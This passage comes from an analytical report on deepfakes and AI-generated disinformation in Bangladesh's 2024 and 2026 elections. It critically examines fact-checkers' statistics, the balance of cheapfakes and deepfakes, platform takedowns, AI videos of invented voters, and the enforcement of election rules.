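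This does not refute Parkin, who was writing only about AI fakes. The share of items also does not measure influence, because an obscure post counts as much as one that millions saw. The figures depend as well on what the fact-checkers chose to check. They worked under the Cyber Security Act, and some may have found it safer to debunk a rumour against the government than one in its favour, though the study cannot test this.

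The study behind the 1.9 per cent figure leaves out most of the fakes that made the case known abroad, because its period begins after the Farhana reel, the Roy clip, the Khan video and "Edward". It also leaves out anything the four organisations did not check.

The count may also be too low even by the study's own criteria. Other reports describe at least four deepfakes that circulated in those weeks: the Tarique Rahman video from early December, the Harun video, and the two withdrawal videos. FactWatch checked the first, and BOOM says it checked the other three, so all four should have been available to the study. Yet Rahman and colleagues count only three and do not list them. They name four independents whom false content targeted, but not Nigar or Begum.

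There are several innocent explanations. Some of the fact-checks on the last-minute videos may have come out after 7 January and missed the cut-off. The team may also have merged the two withdrawal videos as duplicates because they were so alike, or filed one of the four under altered video. Misfiling would be easy because the study's categories are not quite consistent. It names deepfakes as one of seven disinformation techniques, but the shares it reports for the other six add up to 99.9 per cent.

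One more deepfake would raise the share to about 2.5 per cent, and two more to about 3 per cent. Either way, deepfakes were a small part of the false content that fact-checkers dealt with in the final weeks, and Aman independently came to the same view. I would describe the share as "a few per cent at most" and not rely much on a more exact figure.

### Did the boycott remove the incentive?

Sumon Rahman, who led the FactWatch study, told BOOM that the number was low because "the competition lost its momentum after the opposition's boycott", leaving little reason to invest in deepfakes. He and his colleagues argue in the study that the rival camps had few voters to win over because the result was settled in advance. The camps concentrated on defaming each other and on inventing support from outsiders, for example with false quotations from foreign leaders. Defamation and stories of foreign,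 military or civil society intervention each made up 32.4 per cent of the items. Rahman and his colleagues admit that their explanation for the low number goes a little beyond what their research can establish.

I find it plausible that the incentive to deceive voters comes from competition, and the withdrawal videos fit that explanation rather well. The national result was a foregone conclusion, but Gaibandha-1 and Bogura-2 were real contests, and somebody made deepfakes for them.

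The BNP had been threatening a boycott for months, but people still made fakes of its leaders in 2023. The Tarique Rahman video appeared in December, when it was clear that his party would not be on the ballot. Those fakes make more sense as attempts to damage the BNP's reputation at home and with foreign governments, which mattered whether or not it took part. The boycott may therefore have reduced deepfakes meant to sway votes but done little about those meant to damage the party's reputation.

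A simpler explanation, unrelated to the boycott, is also possible: cheapfakes were quick to make and people believed them. Someone who could spread a false withdrawal claim with a forged photocard had no strong reason to learn a new tool, and the Bengali speech those tools produced was not very convincing. If so, a contested election might have had more false content of every kind, but not a larger share of deepfakes. A single election is not enough to separate these explanations, because Bangladesh had no contested vote in early 2024 to compare it with. The next election, in 2026, offers a partial comparison, although the tools had improved greatly by then.

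Rahman also told BOOM that deepfakes are untraceable and very hard to debunk, even for fact-checkers. The Nigar video is an exception, because Raso could trace the photograph and Nigar's pages could show that she was still campaigning. A remark that a politician supposedly made in private will usually be harder to debunk, because a photograph cannot show that the politician didn't say it.

### Meta's removal of a network linked to the Awami League

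In May 2024, Meta announced that it had removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages in Bangladesh for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts play a central part. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024), the operators tried to hide their identity, but the company's investigation found links to people associated with the Awami League and with the Centre for Research and Information, which Global Voices describes as the party's research wing.

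Some pages posed as news outlets that did not exist, and others used the names of real ones. A few had "BNP" in their titles but attacked the party. The other posts praised the government, accused the BNP of corruption and blamed it for violence before the election. About 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of the pages, and many pages had counterparts on YouTube, X, TikTok and Telegram. The network had spent only about $60 on Facebook adverts, which supports Diya's point that rules for political advertising would miss most of what happened in Bangladesh.

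The government rejected the finding. In Prothom Alo's *Misleading information on Facebook, ‘affiliation’ with ruling party*, Mohammad Ali Arafat, the state minister for information, objected that Meta had not explained how the people behind the accounts were connected with the party. He has a point about the published evidence, since Franklin and colleagues assert the links without showing how they found them. According to Dhaka Tribune, the party condemned the removal and accused Facebook of failing for years to stop hate speech in the country. That complaint may well be fair, but it does not address whether people linked to the party ran the accounts.

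TikTok reported a similar case that year. According to Global Voices, the company removed 2,358 accounts that operated from Bangladesh and used invented characters to promote "pro-party narratives" in Bengali before the election. TikTok did not name anyone behind the accounts.

Franklin and colleagues do not mention AI in their entry on Bangladesh, though they do elsewhere in the same report. They describe a Chinese network that shared posters that were probably AI-generated, and an Israeli one that posted comments probably written by a language model. In their general remarks, they say they had not seen manipulators use realistic AI media of politicians "as a broader trend". If Meta had found that the Bangladeshi network was making deepfakes, it would probably have reported this. But the company says it judges such networks by their behaviour and not by their content, so its investigators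 had no need to examine how each video was made and could have missed deepfakes.

The removal therefore makes part of the story more credible, because on Meta's evidence people close to the Awami League ran disguised pages on a considerable scale. Such pages could have spread deepfakes, but the removal does not show that the people running them made any. Bhattacharya attributes the election's deepfakes to "state actors", mainly because the government benefited from them. That reasoning is weak, since supporters can act on their own, and it is especially weak for the withdrawal videos. Their direct beneficiaries were two Jatiya Party candidates, and one of the victims came from an Awami League family. The Awami League had an agreement with the Jatiya Party to honour, so a motive is conceivable, but the candidates' own supporters had a more obvious one. Facebook should have records of who opened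 "Bornil Bogura" and "Gaibandha Gazette" on the same day, but Franklin and colleagues mention neither page in their account of the Bangladeshi network.

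## How the case was cited, and what the 2026 election added

Writers abroad soon cited Bangladesh's deepfakes as evidence, but they drew opposite lessons. In a March 2024 Associated Press report, which Fortune also carried, Swenson and Chan used the fake video of Farhana in a bikini to show that even low-quality AI fakes can be effective in poorer countries, "where media literacy lags". Their evidence is that the video went viral and caused outrage, but they do not report that it changed anyone's mind about Farhana or her party. Poor media literacy may also be the wrong explanation, since the women Sultana and colleagues interviewed said people judge the target of a sexual deepfake even when they know it is fake.

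The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond disinformation and deepfakes* (2024) sorts the fakes by purpose. The institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, searched Google for news of AI use around elections in six countries and read 100 results for each country. It classed the Tarique Rahman video and "deepfakes of candidates in swimsuits" as attacks on particular candidates, and the two withdrawal videos and the Harun video as attempts at voter suppression.

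The distinction is useful because the two kinds of fake work on different timescales, but the labels fit poorly. Rahman, Farhana and Roy were not candidates, and the Nigar video asked people to vote for her rival, so its maker wanted to redirect votes rather than suppress them. Only the Harun video urged people to stay at home. The institute admits that it searched mainly in English, that machine-translated searches worked badly, and that it may have repeated the views of international organisations because it lacked local ones.

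Others cited the case more briefly. According to Prothom Alo, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, included it in a 2024 report alongside examples from the United States, Turkey and Slovakia. The newspaper adds that the Nigar video confused many voters, but the published evidence for that is a few Facebook comments. Ingram wrote more cautiously in *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem* that it was unclear whether "Edward" or any other misinformation had affected the election. But he called BD Politico a pro-government site, which Parkin had not done.

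### The 20-to-1 ratio

In December 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cited Bangladesh to argue that AI was not the main problem. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. They estimated that similar content for the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. They added that cheapfakes had outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in the United States and more than 20 to one in Bangladesh.

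The Bangladeshi figure probably comes from FactWatch's study of the 2024 election. Rahman and Dip report that altered videos and images made up 43.9 per cent of the techniques they found and deepfakes 1.9 per cent of the items, a ratio of about 23 to one. But the two percentages seem to have different bases, so strictly one should not be divided by the other. The shares for the six techniques other than deepfakes fit a total of 139 much better than the study's 157 items. A total of 139 would give 61 altered videos and images, compared with three deepfakes among the 157 items, and the ratio would still be just over 20 to one.

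The ratio of 61 cheapfakes to 3 deepfakes is too low if "cheapfake" has its usual meaning, because it leaves out old footage with new captions, misleading thumbnails and forged notices. Counting everything that was not a deepfake gives 154 to 3, or about 51 to one. But at least four deepfakes circulated in those weeks, and one more in the sample would lower the original ratio from about 20 to one to about 15 to one. Cheapfakes were clearly far more common, but the ratio is imprecise because it depends on only three deepfake videos.

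Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the pattern to demand for misinformation. They argue that people look for information that fits what they already believe and are less sceptical when they find it. A false story therefore succeeds mainly with people who already agree with its message and don't need a polished video to convince them. AI makes such stories cheaper to produce, but the extra stories compete for the attention of the same partisans.

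They concede that this may apply best to polarised, close races in which the leading parties are about equally able to reach voters, so that partisans already have all the misinformation they want. Bangladesh's one-sided vote of January 2024 did not fit this description, so the essay's explanation is least secure for the country with the most lopsided ratio. The boycott, or the tools' poor Bengali speech, would explain the ratio just as well.

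The withdrawal videos also fit poorly with the demand argument. Anyone who wanted the votes of Nigar's supporters had to convince them that she had quit, which they did not want to hear. The point about cost is better supported, because other people spread the same sort of lie with a forged photocard.

Heinmaa and Schaible, in their 2025 study for International IDEA, repeat the 1.9 per cent figure and describe AI-generated content as "not yet widespread". They are more concerned about organised networks. In one example, commentators with invented names and stolen photographs placed articles on at least 60 news sites, and genuine outlets then repeated what the "experts" wrote. They seem to have misread Parkin on AI. They write that pro-government outlets outsourced the work to paid producers, mostly abroad, for as little as $24 a month, but that was the price of a HeyGen subscription.

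The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, collected reported uses of generative AI in the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024 and found at least one in 80 per cent of them (IPIE, 2025). This measure does not distinguish a country with three amateurish videos from one with thousands. The source was unknown in 46 per cent of the incidents, as it is in Bangladesh, where nobody has publicly identified the maker of any of the election's deepfakes. The panel classed 69 per cent of the incidents as harmful, but based this on how reports portrayed them and acknowledged that the effect on any particular election is hard to measure.

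### The contested election of February 2026

Sumon Rahman argued that the boycott kept deepfakes rare in 2024. If he was right, the competitive election Bangladesh held on 12 February 2026 should have produced more of them. An interim government under Muhammad Yunus organised the vote after a student-led uprising overthrew Hasina in August 2024. The Awami League could not stand, so one of the two traditional rivals was missing again, but this time the outcome was uncertain. The BNP's main rival was now its former ally Jamaat-e-Islami, the country's largest Islamist party, which had formed an alliance with the new National Citizen Party.

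Three organisations counted false content around the vote. In *How disinformation engineered Bangladesh's electoral narrative* (Dhaka Tribune, 2026), Zulker Naeen analysed the 94 cases that his organisation, FactWatch, had debunked. Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends*, written for Dismislab, pooled fact-checks from nine organisations. The Daily Star monitored 615 Facebook pages and profiles known for disinformation and hate speech, and Dawn reprinted its results in *Bangladesh election* (2026).

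| Count | Period | Where the items came from | False items | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactWatch, 2024 | 15 Nov 2023 to 7 Jan 2024 | Four fact-checking organisations | 157 | 1.9% (deepfake videos only) |
| FactWatch, 2026 | 11 Dec 2025 to 17 Feb 2026 | FactWatch alone | 94 | 16% |
| Dismislab, 2026 | 11 Dec 2025 to 20 Feb 2026 | Nine fact-checking organisations | 528 | about 12% |
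| The Daily Star, 2026 | Mid-Dec 2025 to mid-Jan 2026 | Watchlist of pages and profiles | 220 | 26% (58 items) |

FactWatch produced both the 1.9 and 16 per cent figures, but they are not directly comparable. The first covers four organisations and counts only deepfake videos. The second covers one organisation and includes all synthetic content, which amounts to about 15 of 94 items.

Raso's count is easier to compare with the 2024 study because his nine organisations include all four from that study. Nearly 70 per cent of his AI items were videos, so AI videos made up roughly 8 per cent of the false election content, about four times the share in 2024. The comparison is still imperfect because some of those videos show invented people and so are not deepfakes. The Daily Star's share is probably higher because the newspaper chose pages with a record of spreading false content.

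Fact-checkers also debunked more election content overall, rising from about three items a day in the 2024 study to about seven in Raso's. Competition could explain the increase, but it may also reflect that more than twice as many organisations were checking. Competition is a weaker explanation for AI's growing share, since forged photocards were still an easy alternative.

Better tools are the more obvious reason for the larger share. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which makes short, realistic videos from a written description, and AI campaign videos were appearing on Bangladeshi Facebook by mid-June, eight months before the vote. AI fakes were also common outside election content. Digibangla Tech's *AI, Misinformation and the Ballot* cites a Dismislab observation that AI produced one in three pieces of disinformation in 2025.

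Still, the contest gave supporters a reason to use these tools. Both the tools and the level of competition changed between the boycotted 2024 election and the contested 2026 one, so their effects cannot be separated. The figures are consistent with Sumon Rahman's explanation but do not confirm it.

Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) describes a study of 72 AI cases, of which 47 targeted the BNP, 13 Jamaat and six the Awami League. Some were deepfakes in the older style, such as a video in which the former Malaysian prime minister Mahathir Mohamad seemed to endorse Hasina. All the main camps used AI. Of The Daily Star's 58 items, 27 came from pages that appeared to support Jamaat, 17 from pro-BNP pages and 14 from pro-Awami League ones. Sexualised fakes also continued. Lokmat Times (2026) reports that the non-profit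 Activate Rights found people had used AI to make explicit images of female candidates.

### Voters who did not exist

Many of the new videos show invented members of the public, such as a tired rickshaw puller or a woman coming home from the market, telling an interviewer how they will vote. The videos are closer to "Edward" than to the fakes of Farhana or Nigar, although "Edward" had a real actor's face.

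For *GenAI Storms Bangladesh's Pre-Election Campaigns*, Toma (2025) collected 70 AI campaign videos from Facebook between 18 and 28 June 2025. Together they had more than 23 million views, and none carried an AI label. Jamaat supporters seem to have started the trend, and supporters of the other parties soon copied it. One of the main pages behind the clips confirmed that it used Veo 3. Jamaat's head of publicity said the videos were not part of an organised campaign and that local supporters were probably making them. Toma took the videos from her own feed, where popular posts are more likely to appear, so their average of 328,000 views is probably well above what a typical AI video gets.

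By January the output was much larger. Abrar and Islam, in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, monitored 21 Facebook pages and profiles and their linked YouTube and TikTok accounts. They counted more than 800 AI videos in the first 15 days of the month, including some that appeared on several platforms. AI labels were missing from 60 per cent of the Facebook videos, about 94 per cent of the YouTube videos and all 50 TikTok videos. Facebook's labels appeared only in its main app, not on a computer or in Facebook Lite.

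The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI* describes one producer, a Facebook page called Uttorbongo Television with more than 90,000 followers. The page had gone by three other names before it began posting AI political videos on 15 December 2025, just after the election schedule was announced. In one video, an elephant handler calls the BNP the "real extortionist". An administrator of another such page told Abrar and Islam that the aim was to see an Islamic party in power, though the pages also brought in some money.

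Fact-checkers' statistics cover only a small part of this. Raso's nine organisations debunked 150 AI items about politics in more than ten weeks, whereas Abrar and Islam found over 800 videos on a few pages in two weeks. Fact-checkers usually test claims, and a video of an invented shopkeeper promising to vote for Jamaat may not contain a claim they can check. The shares in the table therefore probably understate how much AI material voters saw.

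### The return of the withdrawal video

On polling day in Khagrachhari, in the south-eastern hills, false posts claimed that two independent candidates had each quit in favour of the other. Chakma found that the claim about Dharmajyoti Chakma came from a forged photocard that copied a local news site's design, and the claim about Samiran Dewan came from an AI video. In the video, Dewan apologises to his supporters and asks them to vote for the horse, his rival's symbol, much as the fake Nigar had asked for votes for the plough.

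A page that campaigned for Dharmajyoti Chakma posted a clip of the video. This links the fake to the rival's side more closely than anything published about the 2024 videos, although whoever ran the page may not have made the fake. Dewan's supporters replied at 11.09 a.m. with a video of him saying he was visiting polling centres. Dismislab also ran the fake through a detection tool, which gave a 100 per cent probability that it was AI-generated. Such scores can be wrong, and Dewan's denial is better evidence.

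Another AI video falsely announced that Ataur Rahman Khan Angur, an independent in Narayanganj-2, was standing aside for the BNP's candidate. ASM Ferdous Rahman reports in *Night of rumours* that a Facebook post then claimed instead that the BNP candidate had withdrawn in favour of Angur. Similar rumours spread in at least half a dozen other seats, mostly through forged photocards and ordinary posts.

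AI played a small part in the last-minute rush of false claims. Raso counted 95 false election claims in the 48 hours before polling day, by far the most concentrated burst of the cycle, but only 11 AI items in the same period. News-style graphic cards made up 54.5 per cent of the cases he documented. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan, since people in a hurry could deceive voters without AI even when good tools were available.

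### Evidence of effects on voters

Nobody has measured how the AI content of 2026 affected votes. Sumon Rahman told Abrar and Islam that the invented voters would "undoubtedly" have an impact. Abrar and Islam also quote viewers who thanked or blessed the characters as if they were real, which shows that some people were fooled. But a viewer who blessed an invented Jamaat voter may well have supported Jamaat already, as one would expect from the demand argument.

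The engagement figures are no more conclusive. The 220 posts The Daily Star examined drew over two million likes, comments and shares within a day of publication, about 91 per cent of them on posts from Jamaat-aligned pages. Those pages aimed 78 per cent of their disinformation at the BNP, which nevertheless won a landslide. The BNP might have won by more without the attacks, but the engagement did not bring Jamaat victory. Small effects could have mattered in the 22 constituencies where Dismislab found a margin of fewer than 5,000 votes, but Raso does not connect any of those results to a fake.

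### The ban on deceptive AI and its enforcement

The Election Commission's code of conduct for the 2026 vote allowed AI in campaigning but banned its use "with dishonest intent". A commission official told Abrar and Islam that this mainly meant spreading false information. Another clause of the code barred parties, candidates and anyone acting for a candidate from making or sharing false or defamatory content, AI-generated or not, to mislead voters or damage a reputation. Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, thought the law was too unclear and wanted the commission to require labels on AI content.

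The invented voters illustrate his point. They defame nobody when they only praise a party, and the party can say unknown supporters made them. A compulsory label would have been easier to enforce because the commission would not have had to prove intent.

To prepare for the election, the National Cyber Security Agency set up a special cell against false content, and the police said they were monitoring social media around the clock. But BM Mainul Hossain, a professor of information technology at the University of Dhaka, told Prothom Alo before the vote that effective countermeasures were "not very visible". Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026) cites a Daily Star fact-check that found nearly 97 AI-generated items on Facebook despite the ban. Neither Dismislab's studies nor Naeen's mention a candidate or party that the commission punished for using AI.

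Meta had required labels on AI-generated images, audio and video since July 2024, but it relied on uploaders to disclose their use of AI or on its own systems to detect it. Neither method worked for the 70 videos in Toma's sample.

After the election, in June 2026, the commission moved to tighten the rules on AI in campaigns for the coming local elections, as reported in Dhaka Times' *নির্বাচনি প্রচারে এআই ব্যবহারে কড়াকড়ি, মাঠে নামতে পারবেন না মন্ত্রী-এমপিরা* (2026). In July the information minister said the government had launched two projects against AI and deepfake threats, according to BSS's *Govt's launches two projects to tackle AI, deepfake threats* (2026). Later that month the government said it was ready to form a panel of lawyers for such cases, BSS reported in *Govt to form special legal panel to combat deepfakes, cyberbullying* (2026).

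On 3 December 2026 the Chief Election Commissioner, AMM Nasir Uddin, warned that some local candidates might use AI fakes and said the commission would cancel the candidacy of anyone it found breaking the rules. According to 24 Live Newspaper's *স্থানীয় নির্বাচনে এআই অপতথ্য নিয়ে সিইসির হুঁশিয়ারি*, he also complained that people increasingly blame AI whenever something political happens, which leaves the public unsure what is real. He gave no example, but this resembles the liar's dividend that Diya had feared in 2023.
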